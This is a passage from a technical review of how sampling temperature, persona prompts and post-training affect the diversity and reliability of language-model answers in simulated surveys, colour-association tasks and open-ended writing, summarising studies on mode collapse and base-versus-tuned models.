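Lee and Wang (2026) tested that relationship in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* by giving a model one real person's word-for-word answers to a psychological questionnaire and asking it to complete a different one as that person. They did this for 40 people and calculated the correlation between the real scores on the first questionnaire and the simulated scores on the second. They compared this correlation with the one between the same two questionnaires in a panel of 2,058 people.

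For six pairs of questionnaires, the temperature was raised above each model's default. The table shows the average size of the error in the correlation.

| Model | Default temperature | Error at default | Error at default + 0.2 | Error at default + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

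The error grew at both steps in all three models. Each increase is small compared with the standard error of a correlation from 40 people, which is about 0.16 when the true correlation is near zero. The consistency across models is stronger evidence, because all three would show this pattern only about once in 216 experiments if temperature had no effect and the runs were independent.

The most likely cause is that random answers weaken correlations, as in the example of the religious population. The table doesn't prove this, because it gives the size of the errors but not their direction. If the simulated correlations had been too strong at the default temperature, weakening them would at first have reduced the error. Lee and Wang tested no temperature below the defaults, so a lower setting might have worked better, though the results from GPT-3 suggest that lowering the temperature far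 enough would have made the correlations too strong.

This experiment and the Phi-3 results together show that the best temperature depends on the measure. From T = 0.8 to T = 1, the distribution of Phi-3's answers moved closer to the human distribution, while the correlations from Llama and Qwen moved further from the human ones. Because the models and surveys differed, this comparison shows the trade-off less clearly than a single experiment with both measures would.

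Williams and colleagues used both measures on the same models, but they report correlations only at T = 0.9. They averaged each of the ten groups' answers to each question, then checked whether the averages for pairs of questions rose and fell together across groups as they do among people. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated pattern of correlations matched the human pattern perfectly. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the persona prompts scored 0.16, although OpinionGPT had the better spread and distribution of answers. With the questions combined into 12 topics, the scores were −0.02 and 0.24, respectively. By comparison, two random halves of the human data scored 0.999.

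The poor scores can't come mainly from sampling noise, because each group's average for a question combined up to 500 answers. A higher temperature would affect correlations between groups by shifting their averages by different amounts. In the experiment with 40 people, it could also add noise to each person's score. A finding that temperature damages correlations between individuals therefore may not hold for correlations between groups.

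The experiment with 40 people also shows that a model can match a population well without matching the individuals in it. At the default temperatures, the simulated correlations between questionnaires followed the human ones closely across 139 pairs, with an agreement of 0.70 to 0.73. But the correlation between a simulated person's score and the same real person's score averaged only 0.15 to 0.21. Describing each person in more detail helped Llama 3.1, whose average rose to 0.42 when it was given answers to fourteen questionnaires instead of one. Lee and Wang didn't vary the temperature in this part of the study.

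### Emotion ratings that barely change

Temperature has little effect when a model is almost certain of its answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models adopt American, Mexican and Chilean personas and rate how strongly they would express various emotions. They measured variety by the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would produce the same entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. On their six-point scale, this number ranges from 1, when a model always gives the same rating, to 6, when it uses all six ratings equally. The human groups averaged between 4.9 and 5.3, and the models between 2.8 and 3.3.

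The researchers then used the highest temperature at which each model gave coherent answers in the right format. This was 1.5 for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 for Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. The effective number of answers changed by less than 0.3 for every model except Qwen.

OpenAI's model in the study accepts only its default temperature, so its two runs apparently used the same setting. Its agreement with the human findings still fell by one point on the scale from −9 to +9, so one-point changes in the other models could be chance.

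Qwen changed much more. When it answered as an American, its effective number of answers rose by 3.4, from less than 2 to about the human level. Its agreement with the human findings fell from 4 points to 1. At the default temperature, Qwen matched the finding that Latin Americans express emotions more strongly overall, but at T = 1 it showed the opposite. The higher temperature spread out its American ratings far more than its Mexican and Chilean ones, which may have shifted the American average enough to reverse the comparison. Raising the temperature alone could increase the effective number of answers this much only if Qwen's default temperature was very low, so something else may also have differed between the runs.

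The researchers tested Mistral at five temperatures from 0.2 to 2. For most prompts, the ratings did not change significantly, and most of the significant changes were tiny. This is possible if one rating has nearly all the probability at T = 1. For example, if that rating has a probability of 99.9% and the other five share the rest equally, it still appears 93% of the time at T = 2, counting only replies that contain a valid rating.

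Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models sample too few of the available answers and also favour the wrong ones. Their results support this for the models whose ratings barely changed.

### The cost in invalid answers

Higher temperatures also produce more replies that fit none of the permitted answers. In the GPT-3 study, the share of respondents with complete data fell from 59% at T = 0.001 to 42% at T = 0.7 and 24% at T = 1. Some of the missing data came from the human survey, but that amount was the same at every temperature.

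The losses grow quickly because a respondent needs a valid answer to every question. If each of eleven answers becomes 5% less likely to be valid, the number of complete respondents falls by 43%, which is the size of the drop between T = 0.7 and T = 1. Researchers who analyze each question separately would lose far less data than those who need complete respondents to calculate correlations.

The missing answers are also unevenly spread across questions. At T = 0.7, GPT-3 failed to give a usable answer about the 2016 vote in 23.8% of cases and about ideology in 22.6%, but about church attendance in only 0.4%. Such losses can bias the remaining sample, as refusals can bias a trait score (see section 3). *Out of One, Many* recommends a middle setting as a compromise between accurate links and complete data.

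Williams and colleagues chose T = 0.9 over T = 1 for a similar reason. They report that invalid answers increased markedly with temperature, especially for OpinionGPT. At T = 0.9, 5% to 6% of the answers from persona prompts were invalid, compared with 6% to 14% for OpinionGPT and less than 3% for people. At lower temperatures, however, more questions received the same answer from every simulated member of a group. Even at T = 0.9, the persona prompt for liberals gave only one distinct answer in 500 attempts to 17 of the 193 questions.

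In the emotion study, the open models' formatting errors rose abruptly with temperature. At T = 1.5, over 70% of their answers were in the wrong format, and at still higher temperatures Phi stopped giving ratings almost entirely. Mistral also wrote more irrelevant text at high temperatures, although the ratings researchers could extract remained stable. Reading the probabilities directly, as Abels and colleagues did, avoids this problem but only works with models that provide them.

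### Different people or random choice

Even a perfect match in spread would not show where the variation came from. In the example of the religious population, the variance at T = 1 is 1.48, of which 0.88 comes from the difference between the two halves and 0.60 from random variation within them. At T = 2 the difference between the halves contributes only 0.44, but random variation within them contributes 1.22, so the total rises to 1.66 even though the two halves have become more alike.

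Simulated answers can also have about the same variance as human answers but a different distribution. Lee and Wang gave Llama 3.1 a six-item questionnaire without describing any person. The variance of its answers was similar to that of real people, but 60% of the answers were at the midpoint, and the model never chose 2 or 4 on the five-point scale. The entropy of its answers was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for the human answers and a maximum of 2.32. Giving the model real people's answers to a personality questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 at the same temperature, and no increase in temperature raised it by a comparable amount.

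The researchers suggest that the model contains a superposition of many possible respondents, which a detailed prompt narrows towards one person. They acknowledge that they didn't design any of their tests to check this idea. Some of the added variety probably reflected differences between people, since each prompt contained a different person's answers. The entropy score alone can't show how much, because a stable disagreement between two people affects it in the same way as two random answers from one person.

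Researchers can't separate these sources of variety with a fixed-choice survey that collects one answer per simulated person, however many people it includes, just as they can't use a single question to distinguish a mixture of personas from one inconsistent persona (see section 2). Correlations with other questions provide some evidence, but a weak correlation could mean either that the answers are random or that the model misrepresents which opinions go together. To tell which, researchers need to question each simulated person repeatedly and compare the variation within people with the variation between them.

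## Experiments that separate different simulated people from noise

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, but they usually disagree with themselves less than with one another. If a single noisy speaker produces every answer in a simulated survey, asking the same "respondent" twice yields as much disagreement as asking two respondents once each.

Two invented populations name the colour they associate with Monday. In the first, half the people favour grey and half favour blue, and each person names their favourite 80% of the time at T = 1. In the second, a single speaker gives every answer and is equally likely to name either colour.

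| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two respondents disagree, either population | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One respondent's two answers differ, distinct people | 11% | 32% | 44% |
| One respondent's two answers differ, one noisy speaker | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reliability, distinct people | 78% | 36% | 11% |
| Reliability, one noisy speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reliability here means the share of variance in the answers that comes from stable differences between respondents. If everyone were asked once, the answers would split evenly between grey and blue in both populations at every temperature. Asking everyone again shows which population has distinct people, though the difference between the populations shrinks as the temperature rises.

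### Colour associations given twice

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, applied this test to ten open 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. They took the task from an earlier study in which people went through 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", twice and chose the colour they most associated with each one from 88 options. The models instead answered with a six-digit colour code, twice per word for each of 150 simulated subjects.

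For each word, the researchers measured the distance between a subject's own two colours (the internal distance) and the average distance between different subjects' colours (the population distance). They combined the two in a score:

d = average over subjects of |internal − population| / √2

A noisy speaker's words should have equal internal and population distances, so they should fall on the diagonal of a graph that plots one distance against the other. The measure d is how far a population lies from that diagonal. The human participants had an average d of 15.82, and their internal distances were generally smaller than their population distances.

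Murthy and colleagues tried to create varied subjects in two ways. One was to raise the temperature from the default, which was between 0.7 and 1.0 depending on the model family, to 1.5 and then 2.0. The other was to keep the default and put a different text before the question for each subject:

- a demographic persona, giving race, gender, home town, age and occupation
- the first sentence of a random Wikipedia article that was not about a person
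- a sentence of the same sort with its words scrambled

Two models gave too many invalid answers to be included, and none of the other eight reached the human score in any condition. In a regression, the prompts and the temperature both raised d, with coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093 respectively. If these are in the units of d, both effects are very small compared with the human score. The prompt coefficient also combines several conditions, so the ratio of about three to one is only a rough guide.

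The comparison was unequal because all 150 subjects in the temperature runs received the same prompt. If the model produced a subject's first and second answers in separate calls, no persona could carry over between them (see section 2). Internal and population distances should then be equal on average at any temperature, so the temperature runs could not have passed the test even if the model contained many personas. The result shows that raising the temperature can't replace persona prompts in surveys that ask each question separately. It leaves open whether a high temperature brings out rare personas in longer texts.

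The printed formula for d is also weak because it takes the absolute difference for each subject before averaging, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a single speaker picks at random between two colours 40 units apart, each subject's internal distance is either 0 or 40, the population distance is about 20, and d is about 14. But d is also about 14 if half the population always chooses one colour and half always chooses the other. The small effect of temperature on d may therefore be noise. The researchers' graphs of the two distances are better evidence. In every condition, the models' words lay close to the diagonal.

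### Text that describes nobody

Murthy and colleagues report that the unrelated and scrambled sentences increased diversity more than the demographic personas did. This casts doubt on the claim that context works by selecting a persona. An unrelated sentence might still select one, since someone writing about a railway may differ from someone writing about a beetle, but a scrambled sentence suggests no particular person.

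A simpler explanation is that any unusual text shifts a model's probabilities somewhat. Each subject kept the same text for both answers, so the shift counted as a stable difference between subjects. The test can therefore show that answers depend on the prompt, but not that the prompt has produced a person. A persona should also affect many answers in ways that fit together, but a scrambled sentence that moves the answer for "chalk" towards blue gives us no reason to expect any particular colour for "obligation".

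The task may also have been a poor test of the demographic personas, because knowing that someone is a 40-year-old plumber from Ohio hardly helps to predict which colour he associates with "obligation". For the word "skin", where demographics plainly matter, one Gemma model with persona prompts gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who mostly chose light tones. So the experiment doesn't refute the view that context selects personas, but it does show that varied answers are poor evidence for that view, even when each simulated subject's answers are stable.

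### Answers that vary without forming groups

In their second experiment, the researchers came closer to testing whether answers fit together. They asked which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. One set of questions covered ten animals and another covered ten American politicians.

People who think about animals in the same way should give similar patterns of answers. Someone who groups animals by habitat might say that a penguin is more like a whale than like a finch, and judge other sea creatures the same way. Someone who groups them by biological family would choose the finch. Murthy and colleagues looked for such patterns with a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which sorts respondents into groups without fixing the number in advance. It favours fewer groups, so a few stray answers aren't enough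 to create a new one.

For the human participants, the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The probability was very low for most models, and it was generally no higher for politicians than for animals. The prompts raised it slightly (a coefficient of 0.019), and temperature lowered it slightly (−0.018).

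Two random people gave the same judgement about half the time, and pairs of simulated subjects agreed about as often or less. Despite this variation, the simulated subjects did not fall into groups with different concepts, which is the result that random answering would produce.

In the temperature runs, as in the colour experiment, nothing linked a simulated subject's answers to one another. The persona prompts did link them, so their failure to produce clear groups is more informative.

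### Unusual words and new opinions

Written answers can reveal more about a persona than a colour code can, but their diversity is harder to measure. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The questions included what it is like to be a woman in American society and what respondents thought about immigration. The researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each question and identity.

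The researchers measured diversity in four ways. The simplest was the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other answers. For two more, they used a language model to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the answers were. For the fourth, they sorted every answer into one of five categories and counted how many categories came up. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five in 100 attempts.

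Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-4 at T = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 while it answered as Black and white men and women. At 1.4 the text broke down into strings such as "fon resir' potions cutramTes". GPT-4 reached human diversity only at that temperature, and only on the word measure, where nonsense scores well because made-up words count as unusual. It stayed below the human level on the other three measures.

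Changing the prompt worked better. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 different kinds of identity and measured how varied its answers were. Star signs, personality types and short invented biographies produced at least as much variety as race, gender or age. The biographies' score on one measure was inflated because the answers often repeated details from them. Still, the result resembles the one with scrambled sentences, since a star sign should have little to do with a person's opinions.

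Both studies used old models. Murthy and colleagues' models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2023. France and Albinsson repeated part of the comparison with six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Playing college students, the models described five American cities, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 173 real students.

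They also tested prompts that asked for more creativity. The table shows their temperature estimates, multiplied by 0.8 to cover the range from T = 1.0 to T = 1.8, next to the effect of the plain creativity instruction.

| Change in the answers | T from 1.0 to 1.8 | Creativity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | +282 | +367 |
| Word entropy, in bits | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Share taken by the ten commonest words | −5.9 points | −11.2 points |
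| Share of words that occur only once | +3.7 points | +1.8 points |

The instruction reduced the models' reuse of common words more than temperature did, while temperature produced more words that occurred only once, the kind of words that errors and odd coinages would add.

France and Albinsson looked more closely at Gemini 2.5 Flash at T = 1.8 because its word diversity came closest to the students'. They found that its variety seemed to come from compound adjectives such as "gumboscented" and "walletemptying" rather than from a wider range of topics. The adjectives were probably hyphenated until the researchers removed the punctuation, which turned each one into a new word. Many of Gemini's topics matched the students', but the students' answers also produced topics about casinos and gambling, which Gemini's did not. The prompt in this case also asked for creativity, so temperature may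 not have caused the adjectives.

This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that unusual words are a poor sign of new opinions. The temperature at which text breaks down seems to have moved. France and Albinsson began to see stray symbols and fragments of other languages at about T = 1.6, typically in fewer than 5% of the OpenAI models' answers. But these answers were much shorter than an essay on immigration, so errors had fewer chances to occur. France and Albinsson also replaced the clearly broken OpenAI answers with new ones, so their diversity scores leave out the worst of the noise.

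### One-sentence roles and longer biographies

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) reports a larger test of prompts on seven recent chat models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model answered 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots, on subjects such as capitalism and gender. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them. This measure does not reward a model merely for unusual words, but it could still reward implausible or off-topic opinions.

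The model answered each question 20 times without a persona and once as each of 20 different simulated people. The shortest persona description gave only an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, and the longest added a biography of about 150 words.

Assigning a one-sentence occupation increased diversity in all seven models. The gain was about 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative, assigning one of five short personality descriptions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect. This supports the earlier finding that prompts produce more variety than temperature does, but only over that narrow range, and we can't infer from it what would have happened at 1.5.

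More detailed personas did not reliably increase diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation reduced diversity in three of the models. Yao suggests that the extra attributes may push a model towards a stereotype. Even full biographies increased the average distance between opinions by only 13.6% compared with no persona, partly because a single answer already contains several different opinions.

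Yao also divided the 20 simulated people at random into four groups of five. Depending on the model and the level of detail, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Two sets of five answers from the same simulated person would also differ, but Yao collected only one answer per person, so the results don't show by how much. When Yao split the 20 answers given without a persona into halves, about 30% of the opinions had no match in the other half, although these halves had ten answers each and came from the default persona.

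### Survey personas with stable opinions

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did measure variation within each simulated person. They used Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, and read the probability of each survey answer directly from the model. This allowed them to calculate reliability exactly, as

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + average variance within a person)

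Unlike the colour score, this measure is zero for a population that consists of a single speaker, however noisy that speaker is. The benchmark was a group of real Americans who had answered the same 14 political questions twice, ten days apart.

The researchers began with personas that stated only demographics, party and ideology. Across their surveys and models, the simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. For example, a simulated person's view on climate policy predicted their view on veterans' health care far too well. The table shows the results at different temperatures. The correlation error measures how far the correlations between answers differ from the human ones, and a second sample of real people scores 1.10. In all rows, the answers have been adjusted to match each party's overall results.

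| Personas | Qwen: reliability compared with people | Qwen: correlation error | Gemma: reliability compared with people | Gemma: correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.52 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 2.64 |
| Demographic, high temperature | 0.34 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 2.51 |
| Demographic, T = 0.05 | 0.94 | 2.54 | 1.07 | 2.71 |
| Latent-predisposition, T = 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.24 | 1.84 |

With Qwen, a high temperature made the correlations slightly more realistic by weakening links that had been too strong, but it made the simulated people much less realistic. A researcher who checked only the correlations would have seen an improvement. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 brought reliability close to the human level, but members of the same party then gave nearly identical answers.

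Temperature had much less effect on Gemma, whose answers were already close to certain. The emotion ratings that hardly changed with temperature show the same pattern (see section 5). The finding that a high temperature replaces differences between simulated people with noise therefore holds clearly for the other newer model but only weakly for Gemma.

Bang and colleagues' own method specifies the differences between people in the prompt. Each persona receives a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and departures from its party's usual views, such as a somewhat more conservative position than its allies on climate policy. Personas with less interest in politics depart from the party line more often. To keep each persona consistent, the researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities with the ordinary temperature formula at T = 0.15.

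Simulated people who change their minds too often would mislead anyone studying opinion change. In the ten-day survey, real respondents moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of questions. The older methods on Qwen gave 14.9% to 18.1% at the best settings the researchers found, and the new personas gave 7.4%.

The effect of the prompt's content was clearer here than with the scrambled sentences. When the researchers replaced the political details with hobbies and daily routines, the correlation error on Qwen rose from 1.68 to 2.10. Irrelevant details may produce some stable variety, but they don't reproduce the links between people's opinions.

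Even so, these personas are stable largely because their prompts state their positions. Bang and colleagues had to name every survey subject in the prompts, because departures on the named subjects did not carry over to others. A real person who is unusually conservative on taxes and climate would probably lean that way on other subjects too. The model seems to follow a list of positions without inferring what sort of person would hold them.

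The newest model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed the least variety. Its opinions within each party varied 41% as much as people's, and the correlation between unrelated issues was 4.6 times the human level. Unlike the other two models, GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions in one call, so its earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. The researchers did not test how temperature affected it.

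### A test for personas that emerge from the text

These experiments all treated either a prompt or a single draw as a simulated person. None measured whether a speaker who emerges during sampling, without a description in the prompt, keeps the same traits, or whether temperature affects how many such speakers appear. In their interrogations (see section 4), Kim and colleagues compared answers within and between sessions, but only for assigned personas.

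In a simple experiment, a researcher could give a model an opening that implies a person without describing one, such as the first line of a diary, and generate many long texts at each of several temperatures. Raters who didn't know the temperature would score separate parts of each text for the same traits. If a high temperature brings out rarer personas, scores should vary more between texts but stay similar within each text. If it only adds noise, scores should come to vary as much within a text as between texts.

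In this version, the temperature also affects the words that the raters judge, so a cheerful speaker may be hard to recognise at T = 1.5 even if the persona hasn't changed. The researcher could avoid this by varying the temperature only for the first few hundred words, then sampling several continuations of each opening at T = 1. If the raters scored only the continuations, all the text they judged would come from the same temperature, and the continuations of one opening would serve as repeated measurements of one person.

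To rule out copying (see section 2), the continuations should cover subjects that the opening did not mention and include reversed questions. A garbled opening might lead the model to imitate a confused writer, which would be a stable persona of a sort, but not the kind the experiment is meant to detect. The researcher should therefore report how many openings made sense at each temperature and analyse the ones that did separately.

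The experiment need not be very large. With 100 openings at each temperature and four continuations of each opening, the standard error of the reliability would be about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a reliability of 20% at one temperature from 40% at another. A base model would be the best starting point, because a post-trained model may return to its default persona regardless of the opening.

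## Temperature in base models and post-trained models

A user who finds a chatbot's answers too uniform can raise the temperature. This would restore the base model's variety exactly if post-training only sharpened the token probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three opinions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and post-training sharpens them as a temperature of 0.25 would, raising each to the fourth power and rescaling. The probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%. Sampling the post-trained model at T = 4 takes the fourth root of each and rescales, which returns the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

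The same setting would also return nonsense tokens to the low probabilities they had in the base model. So if post-training works like a lower temperature, raising the temperature should bring back the lost opinions before it fills the text with errors.

### Raising the temperature of text-davinci-002

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared two GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave varied responses. At T = 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. It answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template.

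The two models differed in a similar way when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Telling text-davinci-002 that the number came from a fair die didn't help, because it then favoured the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, however, its numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's. Training had therefore not removed its ability to produce an even spread, but it rarely did so when the prompt resembled a user's question.

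The change of favourite number from 42 to 97 is evidence against simple sharpening, since temperature doesn't change how tokens rank. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI probably built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, not davinci, but janus found that code-davinci-002's number preferences were usually close to davinci's.

Some readers suggested that text-davinci-002 was simply running at a lower effective temperature, so janus raised the temperature on the question about bugs. At T = 1.4, the replies hardly changed. At T = 1.9, they quickly became incoherent, but until the first stray token they still said that there was no universal answer. If the model were simply running at a lower effective temperature, new opinions should have appeared before the nonsense did.

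The essay's explanation is that the gap in probability between the most likely token and the rest is too large. A temperature high enough to close that gap also makes sensible alternatives almost as unlikely as senseless ones. Removing the most likely token wouldn't work as a general fix either, because some tokens, such as the second half of a word, should be nearly certain.

These tests consist of a few examples without counts. They also don't rule out a more complicated kind of sharpening, in which post-training affects some positions in a text much more than others. In that case, a temperature high enough to vary the opinion a model expresses would be far too high for the ordinary words around it.

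### Attractors

In another test, janus took text-davinci-002's greedy reply about bugs, changed some words partway through, and had the model continue from there at T = 0. One change inserted a claim that people who believe in bugs naively mistake shadows for substance. The continuation accommodated this claim but still ended with exactly the same sentence as the original reply, which left it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Only one of the altered replies shown ended differently, and it said that bugs are probably real.

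The essay calls such endings attractors, a term from mathematics for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. The base model showed no comparable attractors, even at low temperatures.

Attractors limit how much a high temperature can change a persona. An unusual early token can introduce another speaker (see section 2), but in a model with a strong attractor, the text soon returns to the usual speaker. Replies can then use many different words but still express the same point of view.

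Paul Christiano told janus about an extreme case, a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. The model steered every story it was given to a wedding party. In at least one case, it ended the story with a section break and started a new one about a wedding. Measuring the unpredictability of each token could miss this kind of collapse, because a story can reach a wedding in many ways.

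### The dispute over the cause

In the essay's original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that score highly with a second model that predicts human preferences. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method, apparently ordinary fine-tuning on highly rated answers.

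In March 2023, other researchers repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four number prompts, they found that the base model was not consistently the least predictable. They pointed out that RLHF, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. One user who had written poetry with both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 objected that the latter was much more repetitive. Both observations could be correct, since a model that picks numbers evenly may still write repetitive poetry.

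Another reply questioned whether the collapse was a fault. If a base model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, it may answer "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest, as though a different person were speaking each time. The reply argued that an assistant should answer "probably" every time. On this view, post-training teaches a model to give its T = 0 answer wherever possible, and the loss of other speakers is intended. The reply conceded that a less capable model might say "yes" every time, and that some users want variety, such as to choose the best of several drafts.

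This is a good defence of uniform answers to factual questions. It doesn't cover cases in which the user explicitly asks for variation.

### Controlled comparisons with base models

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested such cases in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o for random choices at T = 1, 200 times per task. When they asked for a number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. When they asked it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, it answered A every time, and it switched to B when they swapped the probabilities. It had used the instruction to find the likelier answer but not to vary its answers.

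The researchers then measured how far the most likely token was ahead of the second most likely. The lead ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats, where each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. The table shows how temperature affects a lead of 14 nats. It also includes 50,000 hypothetical nonsense tokens, each 30 nats behind the most likely token.

| Output | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 16.5 |
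|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | almost 100% | 98.4% | 0.01% |
| Second answer | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 0.005% |
| Nonsense | almost 0% | 1.5% | 99.98% |

The two answers appear in the requested ratio of 70 to 30 only at about T = 16.5, when practically all the output is nonsense. Even at T = 2, the maximum in OpenAI's interface, nonsense is about 17 times as common as the second answer. If the first answer led by 3.75 nats, a temperature of about 4.4 would produce the same ratio, so no single setting could correct the ratio for every question.

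Jang and colleagues compared three smaller models with their base versions on five random-choice tasks to find out whether post-training was responsible. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution.

| Model | Error, base | Error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

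The base models weren't reliable either, but post-training made all three worse. Mistral's developers say they post-trained it with supervised fine-tuning and without RLHF, so RLHF is not the only possible cause. OLMo 2's developers publish a version from every stage, and the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Murthy and colleagues also found less diversity in aligned models.

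According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, an earlier study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, a model's answers after alignment all had the same meaning. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) cite evidence that the stage that reduces diversity most differs between model families, which would reconcile these results.

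Some collapsed characters come from specific training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If post-training makes a new character the most likely one, a higher temperature can make that character less frequent, but it won't restore the base model's ranking of characters.

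Researchers with access to the weights can reverse the change more directly. Jang and colleagues took the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after supervised fine-tuning and added varying amounts of it to the base model. Adding the full difference gave an error of 0.32, and adding 125% of it gave 0.41. Unlike setting the temperature to zero, adding none of the difference restores the base model.

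### Sharpening whole answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters cause part of the collapse by preferring familiar text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters tended to give higher scores for helpfulness to the answer that a base model considered more probable. If developers train a model on such ratings, the theoretical optimum gives each complete answer y a probability proportional to

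p_base(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here r(y) is the answer's true quality, α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same, so it cancels. The remaining factor is the temperature formula with T = 1/γ, which is below 1 because γ is greater than 1.

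Users can't generally undo the collapse by setting T = γ, because the formula sharpens whole answers, whereas the temperature setting works on one token at a time. In the weekend example from section 2, for instance, the enthusiast has a weight of 60% and three equally likely answers that all begin with "It", and the grumbler always says "Awful". With γ = 2, post-training lowers the enthusiast's share to 43%.

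| Setting on the post-trained model | Enthusiast's share |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 43% |
| T = 2, token by token | 46% |
| T = 2, whole answers | 60% |

"It" is now less likely than "Awful", and raising the ordinary temperature can only bring their probabilities closer to equal. The enthusiast's share therefore never exceeds 50%. Even if this theory of mode collapse is exactly right, the temperature control that commercial providers offer can't reverse the collapse.

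### Similar answers at T = 1 and T = 2

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much temperature varies models' responses to ordinary requests. They generated 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, focusing on 25 of the more than 70 models they tested. They then scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. At T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9, the average similarity within one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. At T = 2 with a cut-off called min-p, 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8.

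The cut-off may explain part of this. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction, here a tenth, of the most likely token's. Doubling the temperature turns a ratio of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1. If the software applies the temperature first, a token that was less than 1% as likely as the most likely token at T = 1 still can't appear at T = 2. In a collapsed model, this rule could exclude most of the alternatives along with the nonsense.

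The similarity threshold is also easier to exceed than it looks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas still exceeded 0.8, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity does seem to be repetition of ideas.

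For a more direct measure, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at T = 1, and labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, followed by many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. The researchers argue that users can bring out these rarer ideas with a prompt, since the models already produce them. However, much of the variety came from five models that gave several metaphors at once. Among responses with only one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

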